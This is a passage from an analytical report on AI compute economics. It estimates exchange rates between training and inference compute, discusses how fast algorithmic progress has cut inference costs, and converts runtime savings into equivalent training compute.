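In every half-year period that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores levelled off beyond a certain number of tokens, and the run that used the most tokens usually did not score highest. Newer models generally levelled off at higher token counts. Models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget, so he concluded that the best performance needs both training compute and inference tokens.

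*Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) measures inference compute in FLOP, which avoids the problem with tokens, and reports a similar pattern. Across 19 open models that answered each question once, accuracy rose quickly with compute and then flattened. It flattened below 10¹⁶ FLOP on two easier mathematics benchmarks and at much higher compute on competition mathematics and GPQA.

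Some of these limits come from how people run the tests. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested up to 12 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, allowing between 5 million and 100 million tokens per attempt. When a model's context filled up, the test software replaced earlier work with a summary. The model could submit answers as often as it liked. The researchers ran the experiment both with and without telling the model whether each answer was correct.

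Scores on several benchmarks kept rising well past the usual token budgets. For example, testers typically allow 64,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in many subjects, but scores continued to rise with a limit of 5 million. Ruiloba Portilla found a plateau on the same exam, but he used ordinary runs and lists repeated sampling as future work. Inference can therefore probably replace training over a longer range than his curves suggest, although much of the gain on this exam depended on telling the model when it was wrong.

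Newer models also gained more from large inference budgets than older ones. If each extra OOM of inference improves a newer model more, fewer OOM are needed to make up for less training, and an exchange rate measured on last year's models would be too high. McFadyen and colleagues had no training compute figures for the models, so their curves show only the effect of inference compute.

### Two models released on the same day

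The cleanest public comparison uses two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which were released together and trained to reason at low, medium or high effort. Epoch estimates that the larger model took 9 times as much training compute. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025) gives a similar ratio, with 2.1 million chip-hours for the larger training run and almost ten times fewer for the smaller. Both are mixture-of-experts models. The smaller has 3.6 billion active parameters and the larger has 5.1 billion, so a token from the larger model takes only 1.4 times as much compute, and measuring inference in tokens instead of FLOP makes little difference.

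Ruiloba Portilla measured how many points each model gained when its output became ten times longer. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as many points as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, which tests customer-service agents, the smaller model gained more. The larger model tended to benefit more on harder benchmarks. Each estimate is based on only two measurements, one at low effort and one at high effort.

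A ratio between two models' gains from inference isn't an exchange rate, which also requires the gain from training. OpenAI's published scores provide both. Starting from gpt-oss-20b at low effort, one can either switch to the model with nine times the training or keep the small model and raise its effort to high. The last column assumes that high effort uses ten times as many tokens as low effort:

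| Benchmark (without tools where there is a choice) | 20b, low effort | Gain from 9× the training | Gain from high effort | Exchange rate at 10× the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 37.1% | 13.3 points | 54.6 points | 0.26 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 37.4% | 10.5 | 23.3 | 0.47 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 56.8% | 10.3 | 14.7 | 0.73 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 80.4% | 5.5 | 4.9 | 1.2 |
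| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 40.4% | 12.6 | 2.1 | 6.3 |

These rates are rough because they assume that each gain grows linearly with the logarithm of compute. OpenAI's card doesn't list the number of tokens for each setting, and the true ratio surely varies between benchmarks, but it would have to vary enormously to explain a 25-fold range in the exchange rate. The order of the tasks also matches the controlled experiments, in which extra inference helped most with mathematics and programming and least with recalling facts.

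The HealthBench figure of 6.3 overstates how well inference compute substitutes for training compute. At high effort, gpt-oss-20b scored 42.5%, more than ten points below gpt-oss-120b at low effort. No setting that OpenAI offers lets the smaller model match the larger one, and on HealthBench's hardest questions the smaller model did worse at high effort than at medium.

Tests of other models show the same limit on factual questions. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* reports that OpenAI's o4-mini produced more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at higher effort, but its accuracy barely changed.

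### Reinforcement learning or longer reasoning

When OpenAI announced o1, it published two graphs of the model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition. One showed accuracy against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other against the compute used to answer. Both used a logarithmic scale that covered about two OOM. Ord compared their slopes, and then checked the result against a similar graph from the launch of o3:

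| Graph | Compute increase | Change in accuracy | Points per OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, longer reasoning | 100× | 20% to 80% | 30 |
| o1, more reinforcement learning | 100× | 33% to 66% | 16.5 |
| o1 and o3, more reinforcement learning | 10,000× | 26% to 88% | 15.5 |

Reinforcement learning therefore needed about twice as many OOMs for the same improvement. Ord concluded that 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute is equivalent to 100 times more inference compute, an exchange rate of 0.5. He rounded the 10,000 up, since going from 20% to 80% takes about 4,300 times the compute at 16.5 points per OOM and about 7,400 times at 15.5 points.

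He also checked the rate against output lengths. OpenAI trained o3 with ten times as much compute for reasoning as o1. According to The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*, Epoch takes this figure to cover only the reinforcement learning phase. At equal accuracy, o3 needed about a third as many tokens as o1, a saving of about half an OOM, which matches the rate of 0.5. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on two benchmarks. This would fit another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, but OpenAI hasn't said there was one, so the second comparison does little to confirm the rate.

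Results from a programming contest point to a higher rate. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), by OpenAI, compares o3 with a version of o1 specialised for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. The o1 system generated 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, submitted 50 per problem and scored 213 points. o3 scored 396 with about 1,000 programs per problem and the same submission limit. If o3 had ten times as much reinforcement learning, 1 OOM more training more than made up for 1 OOM fewer samples. However, each of o3's samples may have been much longer, and o3 also had more recent training data. Making more attempts may also be a worse use of inference compute than reasoning for longer.

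Epoch replied to Ord in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). It agreed that when a model can already solve a task with more inference, scaling up inference often looks more efficient than scaling up reinforcement learning. But it advised treating the 10,000× figure "with a grain of salt" for three reasons:

- OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes.
- Ord's slopes rely on a handful of points and may depend on details that outsiders don't know.
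- Methods of reinforcement learning have probably improved a lot since o1 and o3.

The first objection is the weakest. Epoch was responding to Ord's original essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025). The later version of his paper includes a copy of the o1 graphs with relative compute marked on the axes, which do span two orders of magnitude, though the absolute amounts are still secret.

The third is the most damaging, because a change in slope greatly changes the compute required. If better methods doubled the gain per OOM, the 10,000× would become 100×, and the exchange rate would rise from 0.5 to 1. Epoch pointed to an experiment in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) in which such a difference occurred.

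Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 chip-hours to study how reinforcement learning improves a language model on mathematics problems. They fitted this S-curve to the share of problems solved, R, after an amount C of reinforcement learning compute:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

- R₀ is the starting success rate.
- A is the ceiling that the success rate approaches.
- C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the total gain.
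- B sets how steeply the success rate rises.

At the midpoint, an extra OOM of compute raises the success rate by about 0.58 × B × (A − R₀). The exchange rate is this slope divided by the gain from an extra OOM of inference, so changing A or B also changes the exchange rate. Khatri and colleagues found that many choices, such as the order of the training problems, mainly affect B, while others change the ceiling, A. For example, using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. With the less precise arithmetic, no amount of further reinforcement learning would have raised the success rate to 0.55, so an exchange rate at that success rate would be meaningless.

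By Epoch's reading of the graphs, the ScaleRL recipe had more than twice the slope of a common older method. Epoch acknowledges that the experiment used far less compute than o1 and o3, so it can't be used to correct Ord's number. It does show that 0.5 applies to OpenAI's methods of 2024 and early 2025, not to reinforcement learning in general.

Ord's rate also can't be used to remove reinforcement learning altogether, because it applies only between models that have already learned to reason at length. Ord and Epoch agree that reinforcement learning enables a model to use long reasoning productively. A model without it would stop improving long before it had used 100 times as many tokens.

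### Why reinforcement learning needs a separate unit

Ord's exchange rate of 0.5 and the rate of about 2 from Ho and Berg's figures are compatible because an OOM of reinforcement learning differs from an OOM of pretraining, most clearly in the amount of compute it adds. DeepSeek used 100,000 chip-hours of reinforcement learning to train R1-Zero, one of the first open reasoning models. Khatri and colleagues put this amount at 3.75% of the model's pretraining compute. Using ten times as much reinforcement learning compute would have increased the model's total training compute by only about a third.

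A rate per OOM of total training compute therefore depends on how much reinforcement learning a model has already had. On Ord's figures, a tenfold runtime saving is equivalent to 100 times more reinforcement learning. The table shows what that does to the total:

| Reinforcement learning compared with pretraining | Effect of 100× more on total training compute | Exchange rate per OOM of total training |
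|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0× | 3.4 |
| 3.75% (R1-Zero) | 4.6× | 1.5 |
| 100% | 51× | 0.59 |
| 1,000% | 91× | 0.51 |

Every row uses the same measurement, but the saving is equivalent to anywhere from a 2-fold to a 91-fold increase in training compute. The first two rows apply to early reasoning models. Ord notes that an xAI chart from July 2025 showed roughly equal amounts of each for Grok 4, which corresponds to the third row.

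The last two rows, however, overstate the value of a saving. Effective training compute assumes that a developer uses compute well. A developer that already uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining would not scale up reinforcement learning a hundredfold if more pretraining could achieve the same result with less compute. At a rate of 1.5 OOM of inference per OOM of pretraining, a tenfold saving is worth 4.6 times as much pretraining compute, not 51 times as much total training compute.

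Reinforcement learning also gives a model less information per FLOP than pretraining does, less than a ten-thousandth as much by Ord's estimate. In pretraining the model learns from every token of text, while in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens before it gets any feedback on whether its answer was right.

Pretraining can also raise the maximum performance a model reaches through reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues found that a larger model reached a higher final success rate. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the larger model matched their 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. More pretraining may therefore change how much a developer gains from reinforcement learning, which a fixed conversion between the two would miss.

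Ord attempted such a conversion. He assumed that 100 times more pretraining is worth 1,000 times more inference, and concluded that it is therefore worth about a million times more reinforcement learning. The rate between pretraining and inference comes from Jones and from Villalobos and Atkinson, and the result is very sensitive to it. Jones's rate in Hex gives about 225 times more inference instead of 1,000, which would reduce the million to about 50,000.

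Ord's earlier essay *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), published by Forethought, uses the same two sources for a simple rule:

effective OOM = OOM of pretraining + 0.7 × OOM of inference

This corresponds to an exchange rate of 1.4. Ruiloba Portilla states the same figure, but the match is not independent evidence for it, since the rule restates results from board games and from models that predate o1. Ord warned against relying on the rule too much, because the benefit of inference varies by task and many methods plateau.

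### Effort settings in newer models

Developers now let users choose how hard a model should think, which gives several points on an inference curve for one set of trained parameters. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists the results for OpenAI's model of September 2026 on the company's Intelligence Index, which combines tests of coding, science, general knowledge and office work:

| Effort | Output tokens | Score | Points per OOM since the row above |
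|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10.3 million | 43 | |
| Medium | 18.2 million | 52 | 36 |
| High | 25.6 million | 55 | 20 |
| Extra high | 32.3 million | 55 | 0 |
| Maximum | 54.3 million | 57 | 9 |

The scores are rounded, so each step is imprecise, but the returns to more tokens clearly decline. Going from low to high effort added 12 points for 2.5 times as many tokens, and going from high to maximum added 2 points for 2.1 times as many. If more training gave the same gain at every effort level, the exchange rate would be about five times higher at the upper end. A runtime saving is therefore worth more to someone using low effort than to someone already using the maximum.

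A higher effort setting doesn't always increase the total amount of inference. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores and costs on a benchmark of interactive environments. With the standard test software, raising the effort from medium to maximum increased the score from 38.6% to 62.7% and reduced the cost of the run from about $48,000 to $26,000. A likely explanation is that a model that thinks longer about each move needs fewer moves. If so, more thinking per move improves performance and reduces total compute, so there is no trade-off between the two to measure.

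Astra also scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off, twice its 17.5% at low effort, and the run without reasoning cost more. Software that preserved the model's earlier reasoning between steps raised the score at every setting to at least 96.7%, a much larger effect than any change in effort. Anyone who compared two models using different test software could mistake the software's effect for a difference in training.

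Results also differ between developers. In *More reasoning tokens helps Claude, but not GPT or Gemini*, Mühlbacher (2026) tested models from three companies on web research tasks. Only Anthropic's models improved consistently with more effort.

### What released models can't separate

Developers rarely release two models that differ only in training compute. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* notes that heavier reinforcement learning, larger inference budgets and reasoning tokens all arrived within a few months, so a comparison of models from before and after that period combines the effects of all three.

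Training data usually changes between models too. A developer that adds mathematics problems to the training set can raise a mathematics score with hardly any extra compute. The higher score appears as a gain from reasoning in Ho and Berg's method. In Ruiloba Portilla's method, it makes a model with little training compute look almost as good as one with much more, which lowers the exchange rate.

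Distillation has a similar effect, because the student benefits from training compute that isn't counted in its own total. Ho and Berg mention that DeepSeek partly distilled V3 from an early version of R1, then built the released R1 from V3. V3, supposedly the model without reasoning, had already learned from a reasoning model, so comparing it with R1 would understate what reasoning adds.

The choice of benchmarks favours inference. Public tests mostly have short answers that a computer can mark, and developers use the same kind of task for reinforcement learning. Ruiloba Portilla's benchmarks lean towards science and mathematics for this reason, and Ord's main estimate comes from one mathematics competition. This could be misleading, since the exchange rate estimated from gpt-oss scores is about 25 times as high for medical conversations as for competition mathematics.

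Undisclosed training compute is the hardest problem to work around. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 achieved the same score on the Intelligence Index at their maximum settings. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra used 27,000 output tokens per task and Fable 78,000, a difference of 0.46 OOM. OpenAI has not disclosed Astra's training compute or even its size, so the exchange rate depends on the assumed training compute. If Astra had twice as much as Fable, the rate would be 1.5 OOMs of output tokens per OOM of training compute, and if it had ten times as much, the rate would be 0.46. If Astra had less than Fable, it would be a more efficient model, and the comparison would show no trade-off.

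## How large the runtime savings have been

Using an exchange rate also requires knowing the size of the runtime saving. Developers of closed models publish prices but not how many FLOP an answer takes, so most estimates start from prices. Depending on the method, estimates of the yearly fall in the price of a given level of performance range from less than twofold to 900-fold, and only part of this fall comes from better algorithms.

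### What a price consists of

The price of completing a task depends on five factors:

price = tokens per task × FLOP per token × hardware cost per FLOP ÷ utilisation × markup

Hardware cost per FLOP is calculated as if chips ran at full speed. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed they reach, and markup is the price divided by the provider's cost.

| Factor | What improves it | Algorithmic? |
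|---|---|---|
| Tokens per task | Training a model to reason more concisely | Yes |
| FLOP per token | Smaller models, mixture-of-experts designs, cheaper attention | Yes |
| Utilisation | Handling many requests at once, moving less data in and out of memory, letting a small model draft tokens for a large one to check | Yes |
| Hardware cost per FLOP | Newer chips | No |
| Markup | Competition between providers | No |

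Better utilisation counts as algorithmic here, even though it doesn't reduce the number of FLOP, because it lets a developer run more inference on the same chips. The developer can use that extra capacity for inference scaling, as it could with a smaller model. Quantization is harder to classify because it is a software change that often saves the most on chips built for low-precision arithmetic, so an analyst could credit the same gain to both software and hardware.

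### The price of a fixed benchmark score

The most careful attempt to separate these factors is *The Price of Progress* (2025), in which Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT calculated what it cost to run whole benchmarks at different dates. They took the cheapest provider's token prices for each model from Artificial Analysis pages that the Internet Archive had saved between April 2024 and November 2025. They then multiplied these prices by the number of tokens each model had used in Epoch's tests. The data range from 21 prices for 19 models on SWE-bench Verified to 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA Diamond.

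They then fitted this equation to each benchmark:

log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t

Here t is time, and logit(score) is log(score / (1 − score)), which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. The coefficient β₂ is the change in cost over time at a fixed score. The main results use only frontier models, which no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

On this measure, the cost of a given score fell by roughly 5 to 10 times a year. To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues repeated the calculation with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Any company can host such a model, so hosts should find it hard to charge much more than their costs. Finally, the team divided by the yearly improvement in hardware:

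| Benchmark | Models | Yearly fall in cost | After adjusting for hardware | 90% interval after adjusting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | All frontier models | 5.3× | 3.7× | 1.7× to 8.1× |
| GPQA Diamond | Open frontier models | 4.6× | 3.2× | 1.5× to 6.8× |
| AIME (mock exam) | All frontier models | 11.7× | 8.2× | 3.7× to 18× |
| AIME (mock exam) | Open frontier models | 4.7× | 3.3× | 1.4× to 7.9× |
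| SWE-bench Verified | All frontier models | 4.7× | 3.3× | 0.5× to 23× |

The team concludes that algorithmic progress makes inference about 3 times cheaper a year, based on the two open-weight estimates of 3.2× and 3.3×. The closeness of these estimates is weak evidence that they are accurate, since both intervals run from about 1.5× to more than 6×. The team had too few open models to repeat the calculation for SWE-bench Verified, and the data for that benchmark are consistent with no progress.

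Comparing all frontier models with only the open ones gives a rough idea of how much competition contributed to falling prices. Including closed models makes the yearly price drop 1.2 times as large on GPQA Diamond and 2.5 times as large on AIME. Among models scoring 40% to 60% on GPQA Diamond, prices dropped suddenly for closed models but not for open ones, which also suggests that some developers cut their margins. The method can't rule out that hosts of open models cut their margins too, in which case the 3× estimate is too high.

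The 3× figure also depends on counting only frontier models. Across all open models, the hardware-adjusted cost of a given GPQA Diamond score rose slightly, while for AIME it fell by 1.9× a year. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many non-frontier models were built for different goals, such as speed. Frontier models are the right group for estimating what a developer could achieve, but selecting record-setters probably exaggerates the trend somewhat, since even a series of models with random prices would occasionally set a new record.

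Developers and users have spent much of the saving on better answers. Running the best available model on a benchmark became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because the best models were larger and reasoned for longer. Gundlach and colleagues found that frontier models' scores on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast when cost was held constant.

### How much to remove for hardware

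Gundlach and colleagues divided by about 1.43 because they assumed that hardware costs fall by 30% a year. But the Epoch estimate they cite is that performance per dollar rises by 30% a year, which would mean dividing by 1.3. That would raise the open-weight estimates slightly, to 3.5× and 3.6×.

A more serious problem is that these figures may count some hardware progress as algorithmic progress. Estimates of hardware progress usually count FLOP per dollar, but the speed of text generation often depends on how fast chips can get data from memory. Epoch AI's *Publications* page lists a November 2026 estimate by Jason Li that total capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power therefore became about 1.8 times as useful for this kind of inference. If the same had been true per dollar during the MIT team's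 study, the hardware factor would have been about 2.3, and the algorithmic part would drop to about 2× a year. Li's estimate covers a later period and measures capacity, not prices, so it gives only an indication of how large the adjustment could be.

The MIT team's earlier analysis, *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?*, needed no hardware adjustment because it compared providers' mid-2025 prices for old and new open models, all presumably running on similar chips. The price per token at a given score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by 3× to 4× a year when the team fitted one trend to all the models, and by about 12× a year when they followed only the cheapest models in each score range. These figures don't account for the number of tokens a model needs, and the team described the work as still in progress.

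Energy measurements also provide some evidence. Gundlach and colleagues compare their 3× with an experiment that found a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency on the same hardware. But the experiment covered 2023 to 2025, so if the gain built up over two years, the yearly rate was nearer 1.8×.

### Why other estimates are so different

Epoch AI tracked the price per token of matching earlier models' scores on six benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell by 40× a year. Overall, the declines ranged from 9× to 900× a year. The fastest ones all happened in the most recent year of data, so Epoch was unsure whether they would last.

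Price per token can be misleading when models write answers of different lengths. According to Latent Space, an AI newsletter, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 51 on an Artificial Analysis index and cost $15 per million output tokens. About four months later, the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score at its highest effort setting and cost $1.20 per million. The token price fell 12.5-fold, but if Luna uses five times as many output tokens to reach that score, the cost of reaching it fell only 2.5-fold. Epoch has since said that its per-token analysis "isn't ideal evidence" for this reason, and because it is unusually vulnerable to developers training models on the test questions.

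Counting tokens per task removes only part of the disagreement. In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch written with Luke Emberson, Roodman (2026) finds the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks, counting all the tokens used. That cost fell by 47% a quarter from 2023, or by a factor of 13 a year. Roodman does not adjust for hardware or markup.

The rate varies a great deal within that average. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* gives the report's quarterly figures, which convert to these yearly ones:

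| Group | Fall per quarter | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Game puzzles | 39% to 43% | 7× to 9× |
| Mathematics | 50% to 52% | 16× to 19× |
| Any score, just after a model first reaches it | 66% | 75× |
| Any score, two years later | 32% | 4.7× |

The last two rows probably explain much of the difference between studies. Estimates based on scores that were recently state of the art can be more than ten times higher than those based on older scores. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern, with costs falling by 31× a year in the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores and by 1.7× in the lowest. One explanation is that the first company to reach a new score can charge a premium until others catch up. If so, part of the early fall comes from shrinking markups, but the Epoch report doesn't test this, as Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* points out.

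Extreme price falls are easy to find among recent scores. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond. In January 2025, a model from OpenAI's o3 series could do this for 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do it for about 0.04 cents, a 725-fold fall according to Pplware, or about 80× a year. Judging by the dates, this appears to include an 80% price cut that OpenAI made to Luna at the end of July 2026.

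Ruiloba Portilla's estimate of 73× a year is similar. It is a weak basis for a general trend because his data contain outliers, and it is far above the average in the Epoch report.

The estimate at the other extreme comes from a price index of the kind that statistical agencies use. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, combined 64 benchmarks into one capability score and estimated that the price per token at constant capability fell by about 40% a year, or 1.7×, from January 2025 to July 2026. Zhu's three methods of handling errors in the capability score give between 1.7× and 2.4× a year. An index that follows only the prices of existing models fell by 7% a year.

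Zhu's index is lower partly because it describes prices across the whole market, including models that few people would choose. But even the cheapest models that met a given capability requirement got cheaper by only 1.6× to 2.3× a year, depending on the requirement. The choice of models also matters. For 56 models with usage data from 2025, prices fell 7× a year, or about 22× when Zhu gave more weight to the models people used most.

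The choice of benchmarks for the capability score also affects the result. Six of the benchmarks showed signs that newer models may have trained on their questions. Leaving out these six hardly changed the ranking of models, but with two of Zhu's three methods it reduced the yearly fall from 2.1× to about 1.4× and from 2.4× to about 1.5×. Studies that use a single benchmark could have the same problem, with no way to detect it.

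Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task, and here even the direction is unclear:

| Months covered | Method | Yearly change in price per task |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to July 2026 | One trend for the whole period | 36% rise |
| September 2025 to July 2026 | Rolling windows of 7 months | 120% rise |
| March 2026 to July 2026 | Rolling windows of 13 months | 38% fall |

All three results are compatible with no change. Artificial Analysis had counted each model's tokens only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to assume the count was the same in every earlier month. The paper's first version, from August 2026, reported a per-task result, but Zhu withdrew it in the November revision. The data include only 14 of the 87 models that define Epoch's cheapest options, so they can't test the 13× figure either.

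List prices are a poor substitute for these measures. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the price per million tokens fell 600-fold, from $60 for GPT-3 in June 2020 to $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. That averages 3.9× a year, which is close to the MIT estimate before the hardware adjustment, but only by coincidence. Gemini 2.0 Flash is far better than GPT-3, so the price of equal performance fell much faster.

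| Estimate | What it follows | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Cheapest price per token for a given score | 9× to 900× |
| Roodman | Cheapest cost per task for a given score | 13× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost per benchmark run, frontier models | 5× to 12× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | The same for open models, adjusted for hardware | about 3× |
| Zhu | Price per token across the market at constant capability | 1.4× to 2.4× |

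The most relevant of these for a runtime saving is the cost per task on the frontier, excluding the effects of hardware and markup. A developer deciding how much more inference to run would use the best available model and care about the cost of the whole answer.

### Fewer tokens at a higher price

An example from Epoch AI shows how differently the factors can change. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens at high effort to solve roughly 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 reached the same score at low effort with about 5 million.

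The number of tokens fell 8.6-fold, but the cost fell only about 3-fold, so each token must have become nearly three times as expensive. Over a year, the same pace would cut the number of tokens 25-fold and the cost 5.2-fold. Dividing the cost reduction by 1.3 to account for hardware leaves about 4× a year, slightly above the MIT estimate.

The saving in FLOP could be anywhere between these figures or outside them. If OpenAI charges more per token for GPT-5.2 because it is a larger model, the compute per task fell about as much as the cost. If OpenAI raised its markup instead, the compute may have fallen nearly as much as the number of tokens. OpenAI publishes neither model's size, so outsiders can't tell.

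GPT-5.2 may also have had more training compute than o4-mini. If so, some of the saving came from trading training compute for inference compute along an equal-performance curve, and also treating that part as algorithmic progress would count it twice.

### How much comes from distillation

Steven Byrnes accepts that inference becomes about 3 times cheaper a year at constant quality, but argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that the main cause is distillation from larger models. As the largest models improve, the small models distilled from them improve too. Small models then reach scores that previously required a large model, even if nobody has found a more efficient way to run a model of a given size.

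Byrnes argues mostly by elimination. Utilisation can't exceed 100%, and quantization can't use less than one bit per number, so engineering gains of this kind can't keep multiplying every year. He thinks they might add up to 20× over a careless first version and perhaps 3× over a reasonably good one. He credits mixture-of-experts designs with a one-off gain of 2× to 3×. He says he is far from an expert on the subject and has never trained a language model.

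Price data offer some support. Almost all of the fall in Zhu's index came in months when new models appeared, while existing models' prices hardly moved. GPT-4.1 nano alone accounted for 66% of the fall in May 2025, and GPT-5 nano for 43% of the fall in September. Both are small versions of larger models released at the same time, as distilled models often are, though OpenAI has not said how it trained them. If better utilisation were the main source of savings, one might expect existing models to become cheaper too. This evidence is weak, however, because developers seldom change a closed model's price after release, even if their costs fall.

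The MIT team's earlier analysis also found that the number of active parameters needed for a given MMLU-Pro score had fallen. Distillation would have this effect, as would mixture-of-experts designs, overtraining and better training data. In *The Price of Progress*, mixture-of-experts models make up much of the frontier for open models at moderate and high cost, though the team warns that these models are often newer and may have other advantages.

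Other savings clearly don't depend on a larger teacher. DeepSeek's redesigned attention reduced the compute per token by almost three quarters for very long texts. GPT-5.2's saving on FrontierMath came from using fewer tokens, not from a lower cost per token. Byrnes's definition of distillation includes training a model to imitate the results of longer thinking, so it might cover part of that saving. Epoch mentions that Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.

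A price cut on an existing model is harder to explain by distillation. On 30 July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and that of the larger GPT-5.6 Terra by 20% (Willison, 2026). OpenAI credited its GPT-5.6 Sol model with finding ways to spread requests more evenly across machines and avoid unnecessary work when computing each token. If engineering explains Luna's whole price cut, the model became five times cheaper to run without any new training. But similar engineering should have helped Terra, whose price fell only by a factor of 1.25, so OpenAI may also have accepted a lower margin on Luna.

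Byrnes is probably right that distillation caused much of the fall in the price of small models. But the evidence doesn't show that it accounts for most of the overall saving, because no study has compared small models trained with and without a larger teacher while holding the other changes constant.

Distillation depends on developers continuing to train better large models, so its gains could slow if that training slows. Epoch expects that below some size, a model can't have strong general abilities however good its teacher is. It also reports that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the savings on less predictable work may be smaller than those measured on benchmarks.

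### A range for the algorithmic part

A reasonable range for the algorithmic part is 2× to 5× a year, with 3× as a central estimate (0.3 to 0.7 orders of magnitude, or OOM, a year, with a middle value of about 0.5). The lower end allows for chips having improved faster for inference than FLOP per dollar suggests, and is close to the rate from the energy experiment. The upper end allows for cases like FrontierMath, where newer models need far fewer tokens. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also uses the MIT team's result for open models on GPQA Diamond, 3.22×, which it describes as much lower than other measures of efficiency progress. The paper's combined estimate gives that figure half the weight and three other measures a sixth each.

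This range is a judgement based mainly on mathematics and science tests from 2024 and 2025. The statistical interval for GPQA Diamond alone is wider, at 1.5× to 6.8×. Estimates of 10× or more either include changes in hardware and markup, ignore the length of answers, or follow scores that were recently state of the art. Converting one of these estimates directly into training compute would count cheaper chips and lower profits as better algorithms.

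## Calculating the training-compute value of a runtime saving

If better algorithms make inference about three times cheaper a year, an analyst can use a measured exchange rate to convert that saving into equivalent training compute. The result depends on how the developer uses the saving, how large it is, and what other progress the analyst has already counted. All the training gains calculated below illustrate how the conversion behaves and are not estimates of how fast AI has improved.

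### The conversion formula

At an exchange rate of e, a system with g times the training compute can perform equally well with g^e times less inference compute.

Suppose new software makes a model s times cheaper to run and changes nothing else. A developer that keeps its inference compute per task constant can now do s times as much work on each answer. Matching the result with the old software and the same inference compute would take a model with G times the training compute, where G^e = s. Therefore:

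G = s^(1/e)

In orders of magnitude, the training gain is the runtime saving divided by the exchange rate. At a rate of 1, a tenfold runtime saving is equivalent to ten times the training compute. As the rate rises, this multiplier falls towards 1, where the saving is equivalent to no extra training compute.

The table applies the formula to rates from Jones, Villalobos and Atkinson and Ord:

| Where the rate comes from | Exchange rate | Value of a 3× saving | Value of a 10× saving |
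|---|---|---|---|
| Hex, strong play | 0.69 | 4.9× | 28× |
| Hex, all levels of play | 1.18 | 2.5× | 7× |
| Programming, ten submissions | 1.45 | 2.1× | 4.9× |
| Programming, unlimited submissions | 2 | 1.7× | 3.2× |
| Reinforcement learning, o1 and o3 | 0.5 | 9× the reinforcement learning | 100× the reinforcement learning |

The last row counts only reinforcement learning, not total training compute, so it doesn't belong in a range with the others.

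The remaining values of a tenfold saving range from 3.2× to 28×, and even the two for a single game, Hex, differ by a factor of four. The value depends on the task and on how well the system already performs on it, so an analyst needs to know both. Taking the middle of the range would wrongly treat the values as noisy measurements of a single number.

The range also widens quickly as the saving grows, so the conversion is most useful for small savings. For a 3× saving, the highest value is about three times the lowest. For a 100× saving, it is about 80 times the lowest, with values from 10× to about 800×.

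For a general-purpose model, the analyst also has to combine the rates for many tasks. Averaging the rates gives the wrong answer, because the goal is to find the training gain that would raise total performance by the same amount. The analyst should instead add up the improvements from inference and the improvements from training separately across tasks before dividing.

OpenAI's scores for gpt-oss-20b show how much the method matters. Across the five benchmarks compared earlier, nine times the training added 52 points in total, and high effort added 100 points for an assumed tenfold increase in tokens:

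| Method | Combined exchange rate | Value of a 10× saving |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five rates | 1.8 | 3.6× |
| Total gains, five benchmarks | 0.55 | 66× |
| Total gains, without competition mathematics | 0.91 | 13× |

Adding up the gains is the better method, but one benchmark dominates the result, and 66× is far outside the ninefold range of training compute that the scores cover. A point on one test may also matter more than a point on another.

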